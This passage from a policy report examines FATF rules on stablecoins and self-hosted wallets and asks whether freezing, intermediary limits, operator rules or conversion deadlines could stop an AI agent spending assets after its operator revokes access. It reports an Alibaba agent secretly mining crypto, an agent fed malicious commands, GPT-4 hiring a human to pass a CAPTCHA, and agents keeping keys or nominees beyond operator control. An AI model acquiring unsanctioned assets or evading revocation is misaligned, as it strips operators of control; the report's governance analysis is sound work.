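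FATF also surveyed governments about the Travel Rule. Of the 109 that answered this part, 91 (83 percent) said they had passed a law to implement it, up from 73 percent in 2025. The share rose partly because fewer governments answered, while the number with such a law rose only from 85 to 91. FATF did not verify the answers. Of the 91, 55 had not yet issued findings or taken any supervisory or enforcement action focused on the rule.

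In 2026, 23 percent of respondents banned crypto businesses fully or partly, up from 11 percent in 2023. FATF worries that countries may struggle to enforce these bans. Of the 21 governments with a full ban, 16 reported acting against illegal crypto businesses. Governments that ban crypto still have to trace it. China prohibits crypto activities, but its central bank runs a monitoring platform that tracks transactions on public blockchains and labels wallets it associates with fraud, gambling or underground banks.

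### What FATF recommends for stablecoins

FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (March 2026) compares two ways for an issuer to control a stablecoin after selling it. With a deny-list, anyone can use the token unless the issuer has blocked their address. With an allow-list, only approved addresses can send or receive it, and the issuer or another business can identify an address's owner before approving it.

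A Swiss financial institution plans to issue a Swiss franc stablecoin with an allow-list. Banks or crypto businesses will verify the owner of each wallet, including self-hosted ones, and the smart contract will reject transfers to wallets that are not on the list. This comes close to registered form, because ownership can pass only between people whom an institution has identified. In Hong Kong, applicants for a stablecoin licence may start with an allow-list but must explain how they would manage the risks if they later opened the token to more users.

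Deny-lists are more common than allow-lists and less intrusive, but an issuer usually adds an address only after the police ask or it appears on a sanctions list, by which time the money may have moved. FATF acknowledged that allow-lists could drive away people who want to keep their identity private. Allow-lists also reduce one of the main attractions of stablecoins, the ability to pay someone abroad without both people having to go through a bank's checks.

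FATF recommended that countries consider requiring issuers to:

- keep and use the ability to freeze, burn and withdraw tokens that other people hold
- check the identity of anyone who redeems tokens
- use allow-lists or deny-lists where the risks justify them
- limit issuance on high-risk blockchains.

It also suggested limits on transfer size, and a contact point that police can reach at any hour to ask an issuer to freeze tokens. None of this is binding. Relatively few countries had rules that accounted for how stablecoins differ from other crypto-assets.

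An issuer that can freeze its own stablecoin may still have no power over wrapped versions of it on other blockchains. The issuer could freeze the original tokens that back them, but this would also hurt innocent holders of the wrapped versions.

### Why governments left self-hosted wallets mostly alone

FATF's standards put duties on intermediaries, so they generally don't cover a transfer between two self-hosted wallets. Sanctions law can apply to individuals too, so it may cover such a transfer. When a transfer is between an exchange and a self-hosted wallet, FATF expects the exchange to collect information about both the sender and the recipient, even though there is no business on the wallet's side to confirm the details.

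Countries have added their own precautions. Singapore expects crypto businesses to take extra measures, such as allowing transfers only to a customer's own wallet and verifying that the customer controls it. A company in Germany received permission to issue a euro stablecoin on condition that it verify the owner of a self-hosted wallet before redeeming tokens to it. Elsewhere, some platforms limit how much customers can send to self-hosted wallets, and some governments refuse to license platforms that allow any such transfers.

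Earlier attempts to go further met strong opposition. In December 2020 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that later ran the company-ownership database, proposed that banks and crypto businesses report customers' transactions of more than $10,000 with self-hosted wallets. They would also have had to keep records of transactions above $3,000, including the other party's name and address. FinCEN argued that this would bring the rules for crypto closer to those for cash, under which banks already reported transactions above $10,000.

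FinCEN at first gave the public only 15 days to comment, over the Christmas holidays, and received thousands of responses. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the comparison with cash understated the loss of privacy. A report of a cash withdrawal reveals one transaction, whereas a name attached to a bitcoin address can reveal every payment the person has made from it. Crypto companies pointed out that some crypto addresses belong to software and have no owner whose name and physical address they could record. FinCEN extended the deadline. The administration changed in January 2021, and the proposal never became a final rule.

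In 2022, the European Parliament backed a similar idea, that crypto businesses should verify the person behind any self-hosted wallet they dealt with. Industry groups said this was impractical, because an exchange has no relationship with a stranger who receives its customer's coins. The law the EU adopted in 2023 still makes exchanges collect information about both parties. But the duty to check who controls a self-hosted wallet is narrower, and applies when a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet that is supposed to be their own.

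Governments also lack the data to judge how much stricter rules would help. In FATF's 2026 survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated direct transfers between users high-risk, but only 31 of 133 said they collected and assessed data on the size of this market. FATF had earlier tried to measure the market but could not give a definitive figure because tracing companies' estimates varied too much.

### Have criminals changed what they use?

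The best-known figures come from Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain-tracing tools. According to FATF, Chainalysis estimated that stablecoins made up 84 percent of the $154 billion of illicit crypto transactions in 2025, or about $129 billion. For 2024, it had estimated that illicit addresses received up to $51 billion. Crime may not have tripled in a year, because Chainalysis can count only the addresses it has connected to crime, and it may have identified more of them.

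Stablecoins accounted for just 30 percent of all blockchain transaction volume in 2025, according to TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis. This suggests that criminals use stablecoins more than other people do, although FATF warns that tracing companies classify transactions differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

Many criminals, including terrorist groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda, moved towards stablecoins rather than bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. This suggests that the risk of a freeze is not their main concern. Stablecoins hold their value and are easy to sell, and the unlicensed brokers who exchange crypto for cash typically demand them. North Korean hackers stole almost $1.46 billion in February 2025 and moved the proceeds through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. Launderers for North Korea often convert stolen crypto into Tether's dollar stablecoin,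 USDT, before they sell it for cash, even though Tether can freeze it.

Freezing may still have an effect. Criminals may accept the risk of a freeze because they expect to sell the tokens before anyone notices. If so, faster freezes could change their behaviour. Nobody has published a measure of how much illicit money would have moved through stablecoins if issuers could not freeze them.

Some evidence suggests that freezes drive criminals to other assets. An issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione, a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. Huione then launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. FATF concluded that the freeze directly led Huione to develop the coin. The advertising supports this, but FATF's account of the case does not include how many people used the coin.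 A criminal group can also struggle to persuade outsiders to accept a token whose value depends on the group's own promise to redeem it.

Iran could switch to an existing alternative more easily. In mid-2025 Tether froze USDT at addresses linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. FATF, drawing on TRM Labs, predicted that this might push sanctioned Iranian organisations towards DAI, a stablecoin with no freezing function. DAI may also fall outside the GENIUS Act's condition, because the Act defines a payment stablecoin as one whose issuer must redeem it for a fixed amount of money, and DAI is issued by software against crypto collateral.

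## Could such rules limit the assets an AI agent keeps after its access is revoked?

An AI agent usually pays with a credential, such as a card number or password, that a bank or another business checks every time. Once the operator cancels the credential, the next payment fails. Nobody makes such a check on bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet, so the agent can still spend it with its key after the operator cancels its cards and passwords.

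An agent can therefore go on spending after revocation only if it is still running on a computer that the operator cannot switch off, it holds the key to something that other people will accept, and the operator has no copy of that key. An operator with a copy could move the assets to a new wallet before the agent spent them. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the assets normally belong to the operator or to whoever lost them to the agent. The agent keeps control of the assets without owning them, as did the burglar who took the bonds from Lardner's safe in 1859.

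The incidents on record are milder than an agent spending after its operator has cut it off, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes no such case. It does describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in crypto and sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 of crypto to an attacker who had fed it malicious commands. At the Chinese company Alibaba, researchers discovered that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine crypto without being told to. The Alibaba case is the closest to the concern because the agent was trying to acquire assets that its developers had not given it.

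### How agents hold and spend money

Many agents never hold money. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog where Bank of England staff give their own views, Denton (2025) reports that by September 2025 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all announced plans to let agents make payments. Denton also mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A user in this position can prevent a second order by revoking the agent's access to the account.

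Other agents pay in stablecoins. The best-known method is x402, a payment standard that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) explains that a website responds to an agent's request with a machine-readable price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. *A402* (2026), which proposes a more secure version, reports that x402 handled more than 100 million payments worth a total of $24 million in its first seven months. The average payment was therefore about 24 cents, which suggests that agents were mostly buying small services such as data.

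Some agents have wallets of their own. Coinbase and others offer free software that lets an agent manage a wallet, and one agent, Terminal of Truths, promoted a token in its wallet until the holding was worth more than $1 million. An agent may not have sole control of a wallet in its name, since a custodian or the developer may also have the key. It is unclear how many agents hold a key that no human has.

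The sums are still small. In September 2026 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, judged that payments planned or started by agents had only a small market share and were mostly at an early stage of development. Its paper *Agentic Payments* (2026) covers both shop purchases and payments between institutions.

### What researchers and officials have proposed

Denton's proposal most closely resembles the measures governments used against bearer securities. He argues that payments are a good place to control agents because a few banks and card networks handle most transactions and can see and block individual ones. If agents depend on these networks, withdrawing access could work as a "kill switch". He suggests that governments could require registration of wallets that agents control, cap how much an agent may spend, restrict what it may buy, and prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency.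 These rules would apply only to agents, so people would keep their present freedom over their own money. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reports that the Bank's governor also called for an AI kill switch in September 2026.

Marino and Juels are more pessimistic about crypto. They argue that nobody can generally freeze a wallet or reverse a transfer on a blockchain, so harm by an agent with crypto may be unusually hard to stop. They acknowledge that exchanges, custodians and stablecoin issuers can still intervene, and most of their suggested defences rely on those interventions. They also propose spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and tests of how agents behave with crypto before release.

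A third group of proposals concerns identity. Banks must already "know your customer", and several writers now want them to "know your agent". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists five checks, including which legal person is behind an agent, what the agent has permission to do, and who can pause or revoke it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a digital token that combines verified identity with payment details, and argues that an operator should manage an agent's identity from its creation until someone can verify its retirement. The Ethereum blockchain has had a public register of agents since January 2026, but it gives each agent an identity without necessarily revealing a person behind it.

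Singapore has the most detailed official plan. Its central bank worked with eight companies, including JPMorganChase, Visa and the stablecoin issuer Circle, on a white paper published in July 2026. Before an agent makes a payment, a bank would check the agent's identity, permissions and limits. The payment would then go ahead, go ahead with a flag for later review, wait for human approval, or fail. The paper is not binding, as PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) notes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans its own framework to cover agents' identity and the authority customers delegate to them, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

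These plans deal mostly with whether an agent has permission to pay, and less with an agent that has lost permission but can still pay. None of them draws on the abolition of bearer securities, and the comparison is this report's own. Likening digital money to bearer paper is much older. *Digital Bearer Documents* (Hettinga, 1999) is a mailing-list reply to a summary of Hettinga's own view that the savings would be large enough for the technology to survive even if governments made it illegal.

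### How agents differ from human holders

The laws on bearer shares assumed that a person was using the certificate to hide their ownership, and a register succeeds if it leads investigators to that person. An agent's assets may have no such person behind them. The founder of a one-person company could die while the company's agent keeps paying its own computing bills. Or an honest operator may not know that the agent has opened a wallet, as Alibaba's researchers did not know about the mining.

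When a minister holds shares through a nominee, such as a cousin, the register conceals who controls them. With an agent's wallet, the register could list the right operator's name and address, but that operator might still be unable to stop a single payment. A useful register of agents would therefore also need to record who can freeze each asset or override the agent's control of it.

Penalties would also work differently on an AI agent. The threat of losing their shares gave most bearer shareholders a reason to register. An agent cannot go to prison, and a fine would come out of money that belongs to someone else. The threat of losing assets might influence an agent that needs them for some goal, but lawmakers could not count on this, because the agent might not know about the rule or might respond to it unpredictably.

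Duties on issuers, intermediaries and operators are therefore more promising than penalties on the holder. TEFRA likewise put most of its pressure on issuers. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) argues that safeguards for agents have to keep working when no human is continuously watching. A penalty that depends on someone reading a notice in an official newspaper would not meet that requirement.

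### Four policies

| Policy | Who must act | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing capability as a condition of issue | Issuers, and whoever asks for or orders the freeze | Regulated stablecoins, and prepaid credit if the rule extends to it | Assets with no issuer; wallets nobody has reported |
| Limits on intermediaries that serve unidentified agents | Banks, exchanges and payment companies | Accounts, and sales of crypto for ordinary money | Payments directly from one wallet to another |
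| Operator rules on which assets an agent may hold | Operators, and companies that supply agents or their wallets | Every kind of asset, before the agent has it | Operators who break the rules; assets the agent acquires by itself |
| Deadlines for conversion | Issuers and holders | Anonymous tokens and credit, without anyone having to find them first | Assets with no issuer; anything spent before the deadline |

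The United States has already adopted much of the first policy for stablecoins in the GENIUS Act. The weak point for an operator is that revoking an agent's access does not oblige the issuer to freeze the agent's stablecoins, as a lawful order would. An operator who finds that an agent is still spending must persuade the issuer to help voluntarily or persuade an authority to act.

Denton's idea of registering agents' wallets could shorten this delay. The operator would register a wallet when setting up the agent, and the issuer would later freeze it briefly at the operator's request while someone investigated. This would not help with a wallet the agent had opened on its own.

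Limits on intermediaries would work more like a bond's paying agent refusing to cash a coupon. The AI agent would keep its bitcoin but could not sell it through an exchange or open a bank account with the proceeds. Amazon and JPMorgan are already blocking AI agents that can pay in crypto, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026).

How much this policy achieves depends on how often an agent has to deal with an intermediary. Denton thinks it often has to, because hiring people and buying goods still mostly involve the regulated financial system. Marino and Juels expect the growing use of stablecoins to reduce the need for exchanges. If they are right, the policy will weaken as more sellers accept crypto directly.

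Intermediaries would also have to recognise AI agents. On 16 November 2026, financial officials in different parts of the world asked how institutions can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money (PYMNTS, *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents*, 2026). American regulators are still deciding how identity checks should apply to a stablecoin that passes through several wallets before anyone redeems it (PYMNTS, *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets*, 2026). About 170 financial crime specialists who met in Vilnius in October concluded that no institution was responsible for finding out who controls a crypto wallet (GCFFC, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age*, 2026).

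Operator rules would take effect before there were any assets to freeze. A company could let its agents spend only through accounts it can close, or through a wallet that requires a human's key for large payments. The Bundesbank expects operators to set such limits in practice, with a maximum amount and a list of permitted means of payment, much like a direct debit mandate. In November 2026, Coinbase gave customers more control over how their agents trade (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026).

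TEFRA succeeded partly because registered bonds were a cheap substitute for bearer bonds, so the success of similar rules for AI agents may depend on what operators would give up. For ordinary purchases, they would probably give up little. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) questions why a company's agents would need to hold money at all. Even an agent that buys data through x402 needs only a small balance, since $100 would cover about 400 payments at the average of 24 cents. Operators whose agents trade on decentralised exchanges would lose more, because the exchanges' software generally expects the trader to control a wallet.

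Such a rule depends on operators obeying it. Anyone can download the software that gives an agent a wallet, and a hobbyist may never hear of the rule, much as Waterside Nursery's director overlooked the British one. Lawmakers could put part of the duty on companies that sell agents or host wallets for them, since these are fewer and easier to find. Denton notes that legal scholars have discussed holding the deployer, the developer or the platform responsible for an agent's actions, so it is not settled who would owe this duty.

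An advantage of conversion deadlines over freezing is that nobody needs to know which wallets belong to agents. A stablecoin issuer could announce a date for switching to an allow-list. Tokens in wallets not on the list would then stop working until someone came forward, as with Austria's passbooks. An agent could move its tokens again only with the help of an identified person, who would then be answerable for them.

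But the same rule would affect every human who holds the token privately. If holders had the two years or so that FATF suggests for bearer shares, the rule could clear out forgotten or abandoned balances but would be too slow for an emergency.

### An example with $50,000

Suppose an operator revokes the access of an agent that controls $50,000, divided equally among a bank balance, a regulated stablecoin, bitcoin, a privacy coin and prepaid computing credit. The amounts are invented, and the example rests on these assumptions:

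- The bank balance is in the operator's name, and the agent can use it only with credentials from the operator.
- Only the agent has the keys to the stablecoin, the bitcoin and the privacy coin, which are all in self-hosted wallets.
- The agent opened the computing account itself, so the provider can close it but the operator cannot.
- The agent is still running, and the operator knows about every wallet and account and reports them at once.
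- Everyone who is able to stop an asset does so, and the agent spends nothing in the meantime.

The last two assumptions are generous, so the figures show the most each policy could stop. "Harder to spend" means the agent still controls the asset but cannot sell it through a regulated business.

| Policy | Stopped | Harder to spend | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation alone | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
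| Freezing capability as a condition of issue | $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Limits on intermediaries | $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Freezing capability and limits on intermediaries together | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Operator rules that the operator followed | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Operator rules that the operator ignored | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Conversion deadline, once it has passed | $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

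Revocation alone cuts the agent off only from the bank balance. A rule requiring issuers to freeze assets would also cut it off from the stablecoin, and from the computing credit if lawmakers treat the provider as an issuer. Providers can usually cancel credit already, so for them the rule would mainly create a duty to respond to freeze requests.

Limits on banks and exchanges make all three crypto-assets harder to spend but do not affect the computing credit. If the limits also applied to computing providers, the amount stopped would rise to $20,000 and every asset would be affected. The computing credit may matter more than crypto-assets of the same value, because an agent needs computers to keep running.

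If the operator had followed a rule against assets it could not revoke, all $50,000 would have been in accounts like the bank balance. No other policy in the table stops the agent from keeping the bitcoin or the privacy coin. An exchange that knows the agent's bitcoin address could at least recognise coins sent from it, but it could not do this with the privacy coin.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the agent spends $500 of the stablecoin a day, a freeze on the third day saves about $8,500, but a freeze after three weeks or a conversion deadline two years away saves nothing. If the operator does not know the stablecoin wallet's address, it cannot tell the issuer which wallet to freeze. An unequal split of assets would also change the results. An agent that uses x402 needs stablecoins, and if it held $45,000 in stablecoins and $5,000 in bitcoin, a prompt freeze could stop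 90 percent of its money.

### Objections

People could hold assets on an agent's behalf, as nominees did for the owners of bearer shares. An agent can find helpers. In 2023, the AI model GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a test designed to keep out software. The helpers may not know they are working for an agent. However, investigators can question a human nominee and courts can punish one, whereas the agent's own wallet involved no such person. The nominee could also keep the money, and the agent could hardly sue. Using nominees is therefore risky for an agent but still possible. Penalties for people who knowingly help would be easier to justify than penalties for those who were deceived.

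A single permissive country could also undo the rules by taking in the business they push out, much as Panama took in bearer-share clients from the British Virgin Islands. Stablecoin issuers that want American customers have less freedom to move, because the GENIUS Act's freezing condition also applies to foreign issuers. Denton argues that enforcement need not be perfect if enough payments pass through compliant businesses.

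That reply is weakest where there is no company to exclude. In July 2026 FATF reported that almost 93 percent of jurisdictions had not implemented its standards on decentralised finance, according to ANI's *FATF Flags Rising DeFi Misuse by Criminals* (2026). FATF also found that many supposedly decentralised services still have someone in control, so governments may have more businesses to regulate than the industry suggests.

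The loss of privacy is a more serious problem, because a wallet does not show whether a person or an agent controls it. An exchange that must refuse unidentified agents may demand identification from everyone, including people who want privacy for ordinary reasons. Denton's separate set of rules for agents would avoid this only if businesses could tell agents and people apart. Marino and Juels also want controls that apply only to agents, partly because crypto users would reject anything broader. The four policies differ greatly in their effect on privacy. Rules for operators place no burden on people who do not run agents, while a conversion deadline for a stablecoin would end anonymous use of it for everyone, which is a good reason to begin with operators.

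Issuers and banks will also sometimes freeze the wrong money. A business could miss its own payments because software wrongly flagged its agent as rogue, and a fraudster who impersonated an operator could have a competitor's wallet frozen. It is unclear how often issuers make such mistakes. A freeze does less damage than cancelling bearer shares, because the issuer can lift it. Lawmakers could reduce the harm by making a freeze expire within days unless a court extends it, and by compensating owners for errors. Singapore's option of holding a suspicious payment until a human approves it would affect one transaction instead of the whole wallet.

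Abolition took decades, and rules for AI agents may be needed sooner. FATF alone took 19 years to move from a general duty concerning bearer shares to a ban on new ones. But most of the delay came from certificates already in circulation and the need for many countries to agree. American cities, by contrast, stopped issuing bearer bonds within ten months of TEFRA becoming law.

Rules on new assets could still cover most of what agents hold, because operators are only now choosing how their agents will pay. The comparison with bearer bonds is less encouraging for bitcoin and privacy coins, because large amounts are already in circulation, the coins never mature, and those an agent acquires next year will be the same kind of asset as those acquired before any rule existed.
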